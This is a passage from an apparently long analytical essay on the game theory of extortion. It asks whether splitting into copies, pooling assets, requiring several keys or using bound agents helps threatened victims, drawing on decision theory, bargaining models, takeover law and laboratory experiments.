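With these payoffs, cooperation is better by this reasoning even if the twins are imperfect copies, as long as the chance that they choose alike is above 50.05 percent. The threshold is so low because mutual cooperation is worth far more than the $1,000 gained by defecting.

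This kind of reasoning removes one of the main protections of splitting. When Alice requires ten payments, copies who know they think alike don't have to worry that another copy will refuse. If they decide to give in, they can each pay up to $999, and Alice collects nearly as much as she would from Bob. If she requires only five payments, all ten copies may pay, twice as many as she requires, unless each has a private source of randomness.

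The same reasoning also lets them all refuse. The case for refusal depends on choosing a policy in advance, as updateless agents do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a policy as a rule that assigns an action to each thing an agent might observe.

Choosing a policy is especially useful against a priority list, because copies with different places on the list no longer have the same information. Suppose Alice can punish one person and asks each copy for $999. Before the copies learn their places, they expect a policy of paying to cost each of them $999 and a policy of refusing to cost at most $100 on average, so they choose to refuse. An updateless copy that learns it is first on the list still refuses, even though it now expects to lose $1,000, whereas a causal copy would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to have agents choose policies, although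 they mostly write about single actions for simplicity. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for refusing after a threat has arrived. An agent holding the blackmail letter imagines that its decision procedure produces a refusal. The blackmailer has already predicted what the procedure produces, so in the imagined world the letter would probably never have been sent. Refusing therefore looks better than paying, even though the letter is real. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal agents would pay for the chance to commit beforehand to refusing, which their own agent doesn't need to do.

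How often the blackmailer can threaten refusers by mistake before the argument fails depends on the size of the demand. If the blackmailer always threatens those who would pay, refusal is the better policy as long as

chance that a refuser receives a threat < payment ÷ threatened loss.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the payment is $1,000 and the loss is $1,000,000, so the limit is 0.1 percent. (Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent should pay at an error rate of 0.011 percent, but that does not follow from their figures.) For copies who each face a separate demand for $100 and a loss of $1,000, the limit is 10 percent. Bob has the same limit when Alice asks him for $1,000 and threatens to destroy $10,000. If Alice asked each copy for only $10, the copies' limit would fall to 1 percent. A threatener can therefore weaken the case for refusing by asking for less.

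Alice may also visibly bind herself to press her buttons after any refusal before the ten have settled on a policy, and they may then decide it is too late to resist. Baumann suggests that updateless victims might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. In that case her commitment gains her nothing, but if she has really bound herself, she presses the buttons anyway and they lose $10,000.

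A group that has to debate its policy may be slower to commit than a single threatener, which is a reason to adopt the policy before any threat arrives. Copies also risk more from a mistake, because they are likely to all make it. If Alice makes ten separate threats and the copies all wrongly conclude that she is bluffing, they all lose everything. Ten people who judged her independently would probably disagree, and those who paid would keep most of their money.

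### When separate consent is worth more

Unity can also weaken a group's bargaining position, as with Carol's lenders, who did better by bargaining separately. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) traces this observation to a 1977 book by John Harsanyi. When a deal needs everyone's consent and all have equal bargaining power, *n* separate people facing one outsider together get *n*/(*n* + 1) of the money. If they merge into a single bargainer, they get half. Ten people who merged would each expect one twentieth of the money instead of one eleventh.

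In an example from Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, three people divide a dollar. One of them values every cent equally. The other two value each additional cent less than the one before, which makes them weaker bargainers. If all three bargain separately, the first gets 50 cents and the others get 25 each. If the weaker two appoint a single representative, they get 33 cents between them instead of 50.

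The loss comes from giving up a voice in the negotiations. Vidal-Puga cites Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues, who say that a merged group exchanges several "rights to talk" for one. In his own model, groups with more members get more chances to make proposals. He applies it to an example in which two people each expect about 1.135 if they bargain separately, 1.125 if they bargain as a unit with one voice, and about 1.167 if they bargain as a unit but keep both voices.

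It is unclear how much a merged group's size should count. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions in which a group of *c* people has bargaining power proportional to *c* raised to a constant exponent. If the exponent is 0, ten people count as one person and get half the money when they face a single outsider. If the exponent is 1, they get ten elevenths.

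A group's rule for approving a deal may matter more than its size. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two groups that divide a fixed sum and must each approve the result by a vote. A group's share doesn't depend on how many members it has, but it rises with the majority needed for approval. Letting a few delegates handle the proposals reduces the group's share, because the other members will then accept less. In *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, Upmann and Müller (2013) find that when two kinds of workers could form a joint union, at least one kind does better with its own union, and sometimes both do.

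Harsanyi's result requires that nobody gets anything unless everyone agrees. Alice's separate demands don't meet this condition, because she can make a deal with one victim even if the others refuse. If she bargains with each of the ten over that person's own $1,000, and each pair splits the gain from a deal equally, the ten get half of the total gain, the same as if they merged. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, likewise find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members when everyone must agree, but can in other situations.

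The ten could try to create the missing veto by agreeing that nobody pays unless everyone consents. *Hanging Together or Hanged Separately* (Konrad and Cusack, 2014) analyses such a rule for two countries that each want to buy something from an outsider who doesn't know how much they value it. The same arithmetic applies to buying off a threat. Suppose Alice threatens two people, and her button would cost each of them between zero and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. Each victim knows their own loss, but Alice doesn't. She names her price once and will punish anyone who doesn't pay.

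The two can decide separately, or they can agree to pay only if both consent. They can also tell each other their true losses, decide as one and share the costs. In the model, Alice's most profitable price depends on which they choose.

| How the two victims decide | Price for each | Chance that a victim pays | Average loss per victim | Alice's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | $500 | 50% | $375 | $500 |
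| Both must consent | $333 | 44% | $352 | $296 |
| As one, sharing costs | $408 | 67% | $363 | $544 |

The veto cuts Alice's income by about 40 percent, because she has to lower her price to win over whichever victim has less to lose. But she also carries out more of her threats. Deciding as one leads to the fewest punishments and leaves the victims better off than deciding separately. It also brings Alice the most money, so she may prefer to threaten a united pair if she can choose her victims.

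The veto helps only if the victims differ. Konrad and Cusack find that the price under the veto rises as the victims' losses become more closely correlated, and that it approaches the original $500 if the two always have the same amount to lose. Identical copies would therefore gain nothing from this rule. Even for victims who differ, the rule is hard to maintain. Someone with $900 to lose would gladly pay Alice $333 after the other person had refused, and she would accept, so the group must be able to stop its members from paying her in secret.

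## Groups in which only some members refuse

Exact copies of one agent can all refuse to give in to a threat because they reason alike. Most groups are more mixed, and the members who never give in may then suffer the most, a problem Stuart Armstrong described in 2014 in *Blackmail, continued*. A reputation for refusing protects an agent who is threatened alone, but a threatener who faces a whole group occasionally needs to punish somebody so that the rest believe the threat. A member who announces a policy of never giving in is a natural choice. Armstrong's example is American plea bargaining, but the argument applies to any threatener with many victims, some of whom give in.

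Armstrong says that if all the victims were updateless, they would all refuse and nobody would threaten them. Even in a mixed group, perfectly rational people who could read one another's minds would see that punishing an updateless agent gives nobody else a reason to pay, so the threatener would leave the updateless members alone. Since real people are neither perfectly rational nor able to read minds, Armstrong concludes that even a perfect updateless agent "must, it seems, sometimes succumb to blackmail".

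### How many refusers are enough

A reader replied that it depends on what share of the group refuses. Each refusal forces the threatener to carry out a punishment at a loss to itself, so threats become less attractive as that share rises.

Alice's ten buttons can put numbers on this. She demands $100 from each of ten people, and for $50 she can destroy one person's $1,000. She knows how many will refuse but not which ones, and she punishes every refusal. If a share *r* of the group refuses, her average profit per person is

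100 × (1 − *r*) − 50 × *r* = 100 − 150*r*.

Threatening everyone is profitable as long as the fraction who refuse is less than the demand divided by the sum of the demand and the cost of carrying out one punishment. If the demand is twice that cost, the threshold is two thirds.

| Members who refuse | Alice's profit if she threatens everyone | Each refuser loses | Each payer loses | The group loses |
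|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | – | $100 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $550 | $1,000 | $100 | $3,700 |
| 6 | $100 | $1,000 | $100 | $6,400 |
| 7 | −$50, so she makes no threat | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The group does worst when the number of refusers falls just short of the threshold. Six refusers reduce Alice's profit to $100 at a cost of $6,000 to themselves, and the four payers are no better off than if nobody had resisted.

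Suppose each member has to choose a policy before Alice decides whether to threaten them. If exactly six others will refuse, a seventh refuser saves everyone and gains $100 by not paying. If five or fewer others will refuse, refusing costs $900 more than paying. If seven or more will refuse, Alice stays away and one more refuser makes no difference. Refusing is worthwhile only if each of the other nine will refuse with a probability above about 94 percent.

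Resistance is therefore a public good, and those who provide it bear the cost when it fails and may bear it even when it succeeds. If Alice finds out that seven people will refuse only by carrying out her threats, those seven lose $1,000 each before she gives up. The three who pay lose $100 each and benefit just as much from her giving up. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) likewise describes a decision not to pay as a "positive externality", a benefit to others for which the refuser receives nothing. It argues that when fewer victims pay, criminals make less profit and should ask for lower ransoms.

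A lower ransom would help payers even if resistance fell short of the threshold, but whether refusals lower the ransom depends on why people refuse. Alice has a reason to lower the price if victims refuse because it is too high. Victims who would refuse any price, as Armstrong's updateless agents would, reduce her income by the same proportion at every price, so the most profitable price stays the same.

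### Refusers who can be recognised

Armstrong's readers suggested that refusers could make themselves recognisable, so that a threatener would choose easier targets instead. This can work even if there are only a few refusers. With three recognisable refusers, Alice threatens only the other seven and makes $700 instead of $550.

But refusers protect everyone else only if Alice can't tell who they are. If seven of the ten refuse and she can't identify them, she threatens nobody, but if she can, she threatens the other three and collects $300. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann expects extortionists to look for the most vulnerable victims, and recognisable refusers make that search easier.

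The payers then have a reason to pretend that they would refuse too. Someone who claims to be a refuser is worth threatening if the chance that they are bluffing is above one in three. If one payer pretends alongside three real refusers, that chance is only one in four, so Alice has no reason to threaten them. If two payers pretend, it rises to two in five, and she gains $50 by threatening all five.

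People who refuse to give in to threats can also look as if they gave in. A Finnish doctor told Armstrong in a reply that patients' relatives often threatened complaints or bad press unless the doctor sent a fairly healthy grandfather straight to a nursing home, ahead of the queue. The doctor had not given in, and had suffered only harmless badmouthing. In a couple of cases, however, the doctor had done what the relatives demanded because it was the right medical decision, and worried about the signal this sent.

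### Punishing refusers to impress the others

Alice may punish refusers even if she recognises them. One reader pointed out that if she spares them, the payers may expect to be spared if they refuse too. Pressing a button to punish someone costs her $50, or half of one payment. With seven payers watching, punishing a known refuser is worthwhile if it makes each payer just over 7 percentage points more likely to pay.

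Armstrong developed this point in a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. He argues that an extortionist with twenty targets may want one of them to resist, because punishing that one can make the other nineteen pay in full, whereas twenty victims who doubt the threat may each pay only part of the demand. At Alice's prices, one refusal and nineteen full payments would bring her $1,850, compared with $1,800 from twenty partial payments of $90.

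In the post, Armstrong contrasts extortion with "brinksmanship", by which he means threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side offers better terms. A reputation for wrecking deals drives business partners away, but an extortionist's victims can't choose to avoid him. In the comments, he tests for extortion by asking whether it would be worth threatening someone certain to refuse.

Armstrong also considers how the numbers on each side affect the outcome. When many threateners face one victim, such as a government that won't negotiate with terrorists, the victim has a strong reason to resist, because giving in would encourage the others. The threateners have no other victims to impress, so they gain little by carrying out their threats. When one threatener faces many victims, extortion is effective and hard to resist. With many on both sides, he thinks any of several fairly stable patterns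 could arise, and finds it hard to predict which.

This counts against splitting. A single Bob whom many people might threaten is in the strongest position Armstrong describes. If he split, each threatener could make an example of one agent to intimidate the others. The disadvantage is smaller if Bob already lives among other potential victims, since a threatener could make an example of him to intimidate them even if he didn't split.

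Some formal models support Armstrong's view. Dal Bó shows that a corrupt judge who deals with a series of defendants has an incentive to build a reputation for giving undeservedly harsh sentences to those who don't bribe her. In *Credible threats in extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1997) study a gang that invests in advance, while its potential victims are uncertain about the investment. If there are few victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. When the number of victims is large, every equilibrium involves extortion and some expected loss from violence.

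Refusing can also reveal whether a threat is real. In *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, Smith and Varese find that businesses' willingness to pay protection money attracts fakers, who use the Mafia's reputation to demand money. Businesses try to filter them out, while real mafiosi use violence to build their reputation. A business that refuses may expose a faker, but it alone risks violence.

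### Small minorities and fixed routines

A mutual defence fund can lower the threshold by making each punishment more expensive for Alice. With three refusers, she collects $700 from the seven payers, so her threat is unprofitable if each punishment costs her more than about $233. She already spends $50 on each, so the fund would have to add $184. If every $1 the fund spends destroys $2 of her money, as with Bob's button, it would spend $92 per refuser.

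One of Armstrong's readers objected that such a fund would not protect ten updateless agents among a thousand causal ones. At Alice's prices, the thousand would pay her $100,000, so each of the ten punishments would have to cost her more than $10,000 to make the extortion unprofitable. Even with Bob's button, each refuser would need to spend almost $5,000 but owns only $1,000.

The ten couldn't afford to recruit enough allies either. To reach the threshold, 674 of the 1,010 would have to refuse, so the ten would need 664 more. A causal member would want a promise of at least $900 to cover the difference between refusing and paying. The ten would pay nothing if Alice believed the promises and made no threat. But the promises would total almost $600,000, and she has no reason to believe that ten people with a combined $10,000 could keep them.

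Signals and promises also fail if the threatener ignores them. Another reader compared the standard prosecutor to a short computer program that threatens everyone with many charges, gives reasonable terms to those who plead guilty and punishes the rest as harshly as possible. Others answered that prosecutors follow this routine because it works, so incentives could change it. But the routine would still work if only a few defendants refused. To change it, either most defendants would have to signal that they would refuse, or punishing refusers would have to become a noticeable burden on prosecutors.

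If Alice followed such a routine and dropped it only when it lost money, the threshold would still be two thirds, but the refusers would suffer for longer before she noticed. If she would never drop it, refusing would achieve nothing, and even an updateless agent would do better to pay. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the success of a decision theory depends on the environment, and asks what would happen if someone set out to punish agents who follow functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. Armstrong's threatener is a less contrived example, because he punishes refusers to get money from others.

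### Giving in some of the time

The members considered so far either always pay or always refuse, but a victim can also decide at random. This idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In Yudkowsky's solution, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* discusses, a player who considers $5 fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted but averages slightly less than $5, and so gains nothing by being greedy. Most unfair offers are still accepted, which limits the damage when people honestly disagree about what is fair.

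Mikhail Samin has applied this idea to threats. The victim gives in with a probability just low enough that making the threat leaves the threatener worse off on average. Alice gains $100 from a payment and loses $50 from a refusal, so she loses money on average if a member pays less than one third of the time. If a member pays 33 percent of the time, she loses an average of 50 cents per threat. If she threatens that member anyway, the member loses $703 on average, compared with $1,000 for someone who always refuses.

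This is the same threshold as before, because a single victim who refuses two thirds of the time has the same effect on Alice's average profit as a group in which two thirds always refuse. Scott Alexander makes a similar comparison in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, about Muslims in Michigan who backed Donald Trump in protest at the Democrats' support for Israel. He says a threat to vote for Trump with a probability of one third could be seen as a full threat from a coalition one third the size.

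So an agent that splits into ten could carry out Samin's proposal by making seven of its members refuse, without having to convince anyone that it had rolled its dice honestly. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee tells the boss in advance the chance of staying after each possible performance rating, from 100 percent for the best rating to 50 percent for being put on an improvement plan. The employee gets an average rating, which means a 90 percent chance of staying, then rolls a ten-sided die where the boss can't see it and stays.

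The split agent has to hide which members refuse, since otherwise Alice will threaten only the three who pay. Even if she can't identify them, she can threaten the members one at a time in random order and stop after the third payment. On average, she will have punished 5.25 of the seven refusers by then, at a cost of $262.50. She will have collected $300, so she makes $37.50. With eight refusers, she would only break even on average. The agent can avoid this problem by having each member roll dice to decide whether to refuse, because Alice then can't learn anything about the next member's decision from the previous ones.

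The share of refusers also has to rise with the demand. If seven members refuse everything and three pay anything, Alice can ask for $400 each and make $850. Under Samin's rule, the victim gives in less often when the threatener stands to gain more. The ten members could do the same by each setting a different limit. One would pay any demand below $450, a second below $200, a third up to $116, a fourth below $75, and so on. Alice would then lose money on any demand that was the same for everyone. To set these limits, the group has to know what a punishment costs her. Samin advises victims who know nothing about the threatener's payoffs to simply refuse.

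Members who always pay make the rule harder to apply, because Alice cares about the refusal rate in the whole group. If two of the ten always pay, the other eight must each refuse more than five-sixths of the time. If four always pay, the other six can't make the threat unprofitable even by always refusing, so each of them is better off paying. Yudkowsky, whom Alexander consulted, set aside the case of a "partially exploitable population" as more complicated.

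Samin would apply his rule even to a threatener that can't respond, such as a stone with "Threat" written on it, because giving in would encourage people to throw more stones. A critic answered that any driver would swerve to avoid a boulder, so threateners have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Another suggested that threateners could send subordinates who have no authority to negotiate. Samin replied that one should avoid natural boulders but resist those that somebody has set rolling to exploit people who swerve, which would require victims to be able to tell the two apart.

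In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni raises a more general objection to the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The advice works if everyone follows it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response. But the victim avoids adjusting to the threatener's policy for fear of exploitation, and the threatener may avoid adjusting to the victim's for the same reason. The threatener may expect enough other victims to give in to make an unconditional demand worthwhile. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* similarly imagined a proposer who had fixed an offer before learning who the other player was, and so would ignore any acceptance rule that player published.

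If Alice has made this commitment, the ten lose $7,300 when seven refuse and three pay, and she loses only $50. Always paying would cost them $1,000 per threat. Their policy is therefore better than always paying only if it deters more than about 86 percent of the threats they would otherwise face.

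## Who decides whether the demand is joint or separate

Alice has ten buttons, so she can stop after the third payment or punish only the people who refuse. She could do neither with one button that hit everybody. People who expect splitting to protect a victim are mostly thinking of a joint demand, while those who expect it to make the victim more vulnerable are mostly thinking of separate demands, so both can be right. They mainly disagree about which kind of demand a threatener will be able to make.

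A threatener who can choose the type of demand will usually make separate demands or use a priority list. Either can bring Alice almost $10,000, but a joint demand that all ten must meet may bring her less than $1,000.

Even with one button that hits everybody, Alice can make a joint demand work better by offering refunds, or by collecting in order and letting everyone see who has paid. Suppose she needs all ten payments and asks for $999 each. If nine people have paid, the tenth will pay to avoid losing $1,000. The ninth foresees this and pays too, and so on back to the first. If five payments are enough, the first five people refuse because they know the last five will then have to pay. Alice collects $4,995 without pressing the button.

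This works only if the early payers trust the later ones. If each victim has a 10 percent chance of refusing regardless of what the others do, the first would pay at most about $387. That is still almost four times the $100 limit when each of the ten had to guess what the others were doing.

### Two offers to the same shareholders

Company takeovers show how much the form of an offer can matter. A buyer can seek control of a company through a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price. Most tender offers are ordinary trade, but some leave shareholders worse off than if nobody had made an offer.

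Suppose a company has 100 shares, each worth $50 and each owned by a different person. A buyer with 51 shares would control the company and run it better, raising each share's value to $80. He offers $60 a share, but only if at least 51 owners sell. An owner who assumes that her decision won't determine whether the offer succeeds has no reason to accept. If it fails, she has a share worth $50 whatever she decided. If it succeeds, she gets $60 by selling or has a share worth $80 by keeping it. The other owners reason the same way, so the offer fails.

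Any price below $80 fails for the same reason, and at $80 the buyer makes no profit. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, used this argument to dispute the common belief that a badly run company with many small shareholders is vulnerable to a takeover. The owners are hard to buy out cheaply, but they also miss a deal at $60 that would have made them all richer.

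Now suppose the buyer has no plans to improve anything. He offers $45 each for 51 shares and announces that once he is in control, he will force the remaining owners to sell for $30. If more than 51 people accept, he buys the same fraction of each person's shares at the higher price. Someone who expects everyone else to sell can get $30 by holding out. By selling she gets, on average,

0.51 × 45 + 0.49 × 30 = $37.65.

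So she sells, although both prices are below $50. If everyone does this, the owners receive $3,765 for a company worth $5,000.

She would lose $5 by selling only if exactly 50 others sold, because her share would then give the buyer his majority and she would get $45 instead of keeping $50. Selling gains her at least $7.65 if the buyer would have won without her, which she will usually think much more likely. If she is confident that the offer will fail, however, she has no reason to sell, so the owners are also safe if they all expect one another to refuse. The buyer can remove this protection by raising the higher price to $51. Selling is then never worse than refusing, and he still pays only $40.71 a share on average.

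An owner who refuses when most others accept does better than the sellers under the first offer and worse under the second. Joint and separate demands on Alice's ten victims differ in the same way.

Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor, analysed how takeover offers can distort shareholders' choices in *The Pressure to Tender* (1987). In *The Case Against Board Veto in Corporate Takeovers* (2002), he argues that banning two-price offers wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a buyer offers $100 now and promises the same $100 in four months to anyone who holds out. At 6 percent annual interest, the later payment is worth about $98 today. A shareholder who thinks the offer will probably succeed without her sells to avoid losing about $2, even if she would prefer the company to stay independent.

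A harmful buyer can also win by taking value from the people who keep their shares. For example, he might have the company sell its property cheaply to another business he owns. Grossman and Hart discuss company charters that permit this because it lets a good buyer overcome free-riding. Bagnoli and Lipman (1985), in *Successful Takeovers without Exclusion*, show that it can also let a bad buyer take over. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and a buyer would run it so poorly that a share's value fell from $50 to $31, but could take $20 from each share he didn't buy. If he paid just over $50 each for 51 shares, he would lose about $969 on those and take $980 from the other 49. He would make a small profit, although the takeover would reduce the company's total value by $1,900.

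### When there are only a few owners

In Grossman and Hart's model, shareholders refuse $60 because none of them expects to affect the outcome. Bagnoli and Lipman point out that this can't be true of every shareholder if their number is finite. With ten shareholders and six shares needed for control, there are equilibria in which exactly six shareholders sell at $60. None of the six wants to back out, because the takeover would then fail and leave that shareholder with a share worth $50. The other four keep shares now worth $80.

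If the ten owners can't arrange who sells, there is also an equilibrium in which each sells with the same probability. The buyer then does best to offer about $64.50 to anyone who will sell. Each owner accepts with a probability of 0.6, and the buyer gains control 63 percent of the time. He makes about $45 on average, which is 15 percent of the $300 he could add to the company's value. With 1,000 owners, he could expect only about 1.3 percent of the gain.

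Bagnoli and Lipman find that the buyer can do much better by offering $50.01 a share on the condition that everybody sells. This offer resembles Alice's demand for ten payments, but it doesn't frighten anyone, because the buyer takes no shares if somebody refuses.

Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus?*, likewise find that a buyer may capture a significant part of the gain when shareholdings are large and unequal. Segal traces both results to the assumption that a company's value jumps at the moment the buyer gains control. If the value instead rises smoothly with the number of shares the buyer owns, and he makes each owner a separate offer, small owners again have almost no influence and he earns almost nothing. Bebchuk (1988), in *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares*, drops a different assumption, that everyone can predict whether an offer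 will succeed. An offer between $50 and $80 then has some chance of success and is profitable on average, before counting the cost of making it.

Large owners can better resist a buyer who tries to force shareholders out. Gomes (2001) models traders who collect big blocks of shares during a takeover and can block the forced purchase of the remaining shares. The buyer has to open with a high price to keep them from blocking it. A single owner would be the hardest to coerce, since she would never accept an average of $37.65 for shares that would be worth $50 if she kept them. But she might accept $60, which scattered owners would refuse.

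### Letting the group vote

Bebchuk's remedy is to ask shareholders separately whether they want the takeover to happen and whether they want to sell their own shares if it does. The buyer may go ahead only if a majority votes for the takeover, and then every shareholder gets the same chance to sell, including those who voted no. In the two-price example, an owner who thinks her share is worth $50 will vote no, because she can do so without risking being left with $30. Israel adopted an arrangement of this kind in its company law after Bebchuk and Uriel Procaccia proposed it.

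A vote turns separate decisions into a joint one only if the person making the offer has to respect it. The shareholders are protected because the law controls the form of the offer, and a court can stop a buyer who lost the vote from taking control. If Alice's ten victims voted not to pay, she could still visit them one at a time, and those who paid would still be safer than those who didn't. The ten need some other way to stop her from making separate demands.

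### Harm that cannot be divided

Alice can make fully separate demands only if she can spare one victim whatever the others do. Some kinds of harm don't allow this. If ten people own a ship and she threatens to sink it, she can't spare one owner's tenth. If they share a secret, publishing it may expose all of them. If they live below a dam, she can't flood one house without flooding the next.

In each case she could still pick one person and ask for $999. That person would pay to avoid losing $1,000, but this is only a tenth of what Bob would pay. Repeating the threat against the others would be harder than with ten buttons, because anyone who has paid is in danger again as soon as she threatens the next person. People will therefore hesitate to pay unless they expect her to stop or expect the others to pay as well.

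Threateners can sometimes divide a harm that looks indivisible. For example, someone with a compromising document can offer to black out the names of those who pay. If the harm really can't be divided, Alice can also threaten one that can, such as damage to the homes of the ship's owners.

She also needs to know who has paid. If the ten put their money into an unmarked box, she learns only the total, and her demand is joint even if she has ten buttons. She can get around this by asking each person for a slightly different amount or by collecting in person. Anonymous payment also causes problems for honest business, because people who pay this way can't prove that they have settled their bills.

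### Pooling what the victims own

The ten could make a threat less divisible by pooling their money in a company they own equally. If Alice can destroy only $1,000, each owner loses $100 whichever assets she targets, so a priority list no longer helps her. Because the owners already share the loss, they don't have to trust a promise of compensation, as they would with a mutual fund.

Alice could respond by threatening something they haven't pooled, such as their homes or their safety. She could also threaten the manager who controls the company's account, since pooling means she only has to frighten one person. If she could destroy $1,000 of his own money, he might hand over the owners' $10,000 to save it, because most of the $10,000 isn't his.

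Managers cause problems in ordinary times as well. In *Target Managers as Negotiating Agents for Target Shareholders in Tender Offers*, Oesterle (1985) replied to scholars who wanted managers to stay passive during takeovers. A strong negotiator can protect shareholders who would otherwise sell too cheaply, but may have other priorities.

Bebchuk describes how much power American boards gained over takeovers. A "poison pill" makes it ruinously expensive to buy more than a set share of a company, commonly 10 to 20 percent, unless the directors agree. If only some of the directors face election each year, a hostile buyer may have to win two elections, held a year apart, to replace enough of them. In one sample of some 2,400 companies, about 58 percent elected their boards this way. Bebchuk finds no good evidence that boards with a veto bargain for a higher price, as supporters say they can,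 and cites evidence that managers accept less for the shareholders when a deal treats the managers well.

Pooling also has everyday drawbacks. An owner who works to increase the company's wealth keeps only a tenth of the gain, and one who needs money quickly may have to ask the others for it.

### Requiring several people to agree

Bob could keep sole ownership of his money but give up the power to pay it out alone. For example, he could put it in an account that opens only with several keys and give the keys to five people, so that Alice would get nothing by frightening just one of them.

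How well this works depends heavily on the number of keys required. Suppose each keyholder who hears of a threat has an 80 percent chance of agreeing to pay, independently of the others, and a 5 percent chance of losing the key in a given year. If too few keys are left, Bob can't get at his money.

| Keys needed to pay | Chance that Alice gets paid | Chance that Bob is locked out within a year |
|---|---|---|
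| 1, held by one person | 80% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 23% |

Alice's original threat to Bob is worth making only if the chance of payment is above one in three. Only the strictest rule keeps the chance below that, and only slightly, while giving Bob almost a one in four chance of losing access to his money within a year. Requiring three keys out of five is much safer against accidents, but it makes payment more likely than if one person decided, because payment can go ahead without the two most stubborn keyholders.

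The keyholders are also unlikely to decide independently. If they all care about Bob and believe the threat, they may all agree to pay. They protect him better if they care more about a rule against paying than about what happens to him, but Bob may be uncomfortable choosing keyholders for that quality. Alice can also threaten the keyholders themselves. If each of the five has something to lose, she can make a separate demand of each, as she could with any other group. Spreading the keys among people she can't identify or reach makes this harder, but it also slows Bob's other payments.

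Any keyholder whose approval is required can also extort the group, by refusing to approve a legitimate payment until the others offer a reward. A group that requires unanimity to keep Alice from getting money may therefore end up paying its own members. American law once required shareholders to agree unanimously before a company could be sold, and states later allowed majority approval because a single shareholder could block a sale.

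The ten can apply a similar rule to money they own separately by agreeing that nobody pays unless several others consent. As with the veto in Konrad and Cusack's model, they then have to stop members from paying Alice in secret. Locks on the accounts would prevent secret payments better than a promise, since a frightened person can break a promise alone.

### Negotiators who cannot give in

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent with instructions the agent can't change, provided the other side can see that the agent can't change them. Suppose Bob's agent may spend up to $200 and nobody can reach Bob before Alice's deadline. Alice can gain at most $200, and pressing the button would still cost her $500. For the threat to be worth making, she now needs a chance of payment above 71 percent instead of one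 in three.

Bob has to be out of reach. Bebchuk notes that lawyers regularly bargain for clients who remain free to accept any offer, and Alice could wait for such a client to give in. She could also extend her deadline, ask for $200 several times, or threaten the agent. If she has already bound herself to press the button after a refusal, Bob may lose $10,000 because his agent couldn't spend another $800. Even when nobody is threatening Bob, the same limit would stop the agent from accepting a bargain or paying for an urgent repair.

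Schelling also considered agents who have their own reasons to be tough. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more believably than a driver with a single accident, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The ten could hand their negotiations to a firm that would lose business if it ever paid an extortionist. But the firm would still have that reason to refuse when one of its clients would be much better off paying, and Alice might try to deal with that client directly.

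In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that a victim could deliberately make giving in worse for itself, for instance by publicly promising never to do it, so that giving in would damage its credibility. One of the ten could instead deposit $900 with a trustee, who would give the money away if the member ever paid Alice. Paying her $100 would then cost as much as losing $1,000 to her button, provided the button couldn't affect the deposit. Alice could lower her demand, but even paying her $10 would cost the member $910 in total, which leaves little reason to pay if there is any real chance that she is bluffing. She would do better to offer to keep the payment secret. The member also can't use the $900 while the trustee holds it.

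Baumann also suggests holding wealth in forms that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge. A group could do this by giving each member one part of a design that works only when complete. Alice would gain nothing from frightening only one member, and a single refusal would leave her with a useless design. She could still ask for money or labour instead. The members would also need all ten parts to use the design themselves, so one absence or lost part would stop their work.

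## Laboratory experiments on whether threatened groups hold together

When Alice threatens ten victims, what each one does depends largely on what they expect the others to do, and theory often allows more than one outcome. To learn which outcomes are more likely, economists have put small groups of people in similar positions and paid them according to their choices.

### Taking from one player and rewarding the other

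Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, studied a leader who faces two other players, A and B. The leader can leave both alone, take from both, or take from one and give the other a share. A and B then decide at the same time whether to resist, and each player who resists loses 1 point. Resistance works only if both resist.

| What happens | Leader | A | B |
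|---|---|---|---|
| Leader leaves both alone | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader takes from both | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Leader takes from A and rewards B | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| A and B both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the leader takes from both, A and B each gain 5 points by resisting together. If the leader takes only from A, B loses 2 points by helping. A selfish B therefore won't help, and A has no reason to resist alone. In the same case, one person who held both positions would have 14 points after resisting and 11 after giving in. She would always resist, so the leader would do best to leave her alone. The game therefore tests whether two separate people can manage the joint retaliation that Baumann's defence depends on.

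The data come from 522 students in the United States and Australia, each of whom played about 50 rounds. In some sessions the groups changed every round. In others they stayed together for eight rounds, for all 50, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half the conditions, A and B could tell each other privately whether they intended to resist, although they didn't have to keep their word.

In the first ten rounds, A and B defeated 69 percent of leaders' attempts to take from both of them. At that rate, such an attempt earns the leader about 3.7 points on average, compared with 6 for leaving both players alone. Leaders soon switched to targeting one player, as they did in more than 95 percent of later attempts. The table shows how often leaders tried to take anything after round 20, and how often both players resisted an attempt against one of them.

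| Time the group stayed together | Leader tries, no messages | Leader tries, with messages | Both resist, no messages | Both resist, with messages |
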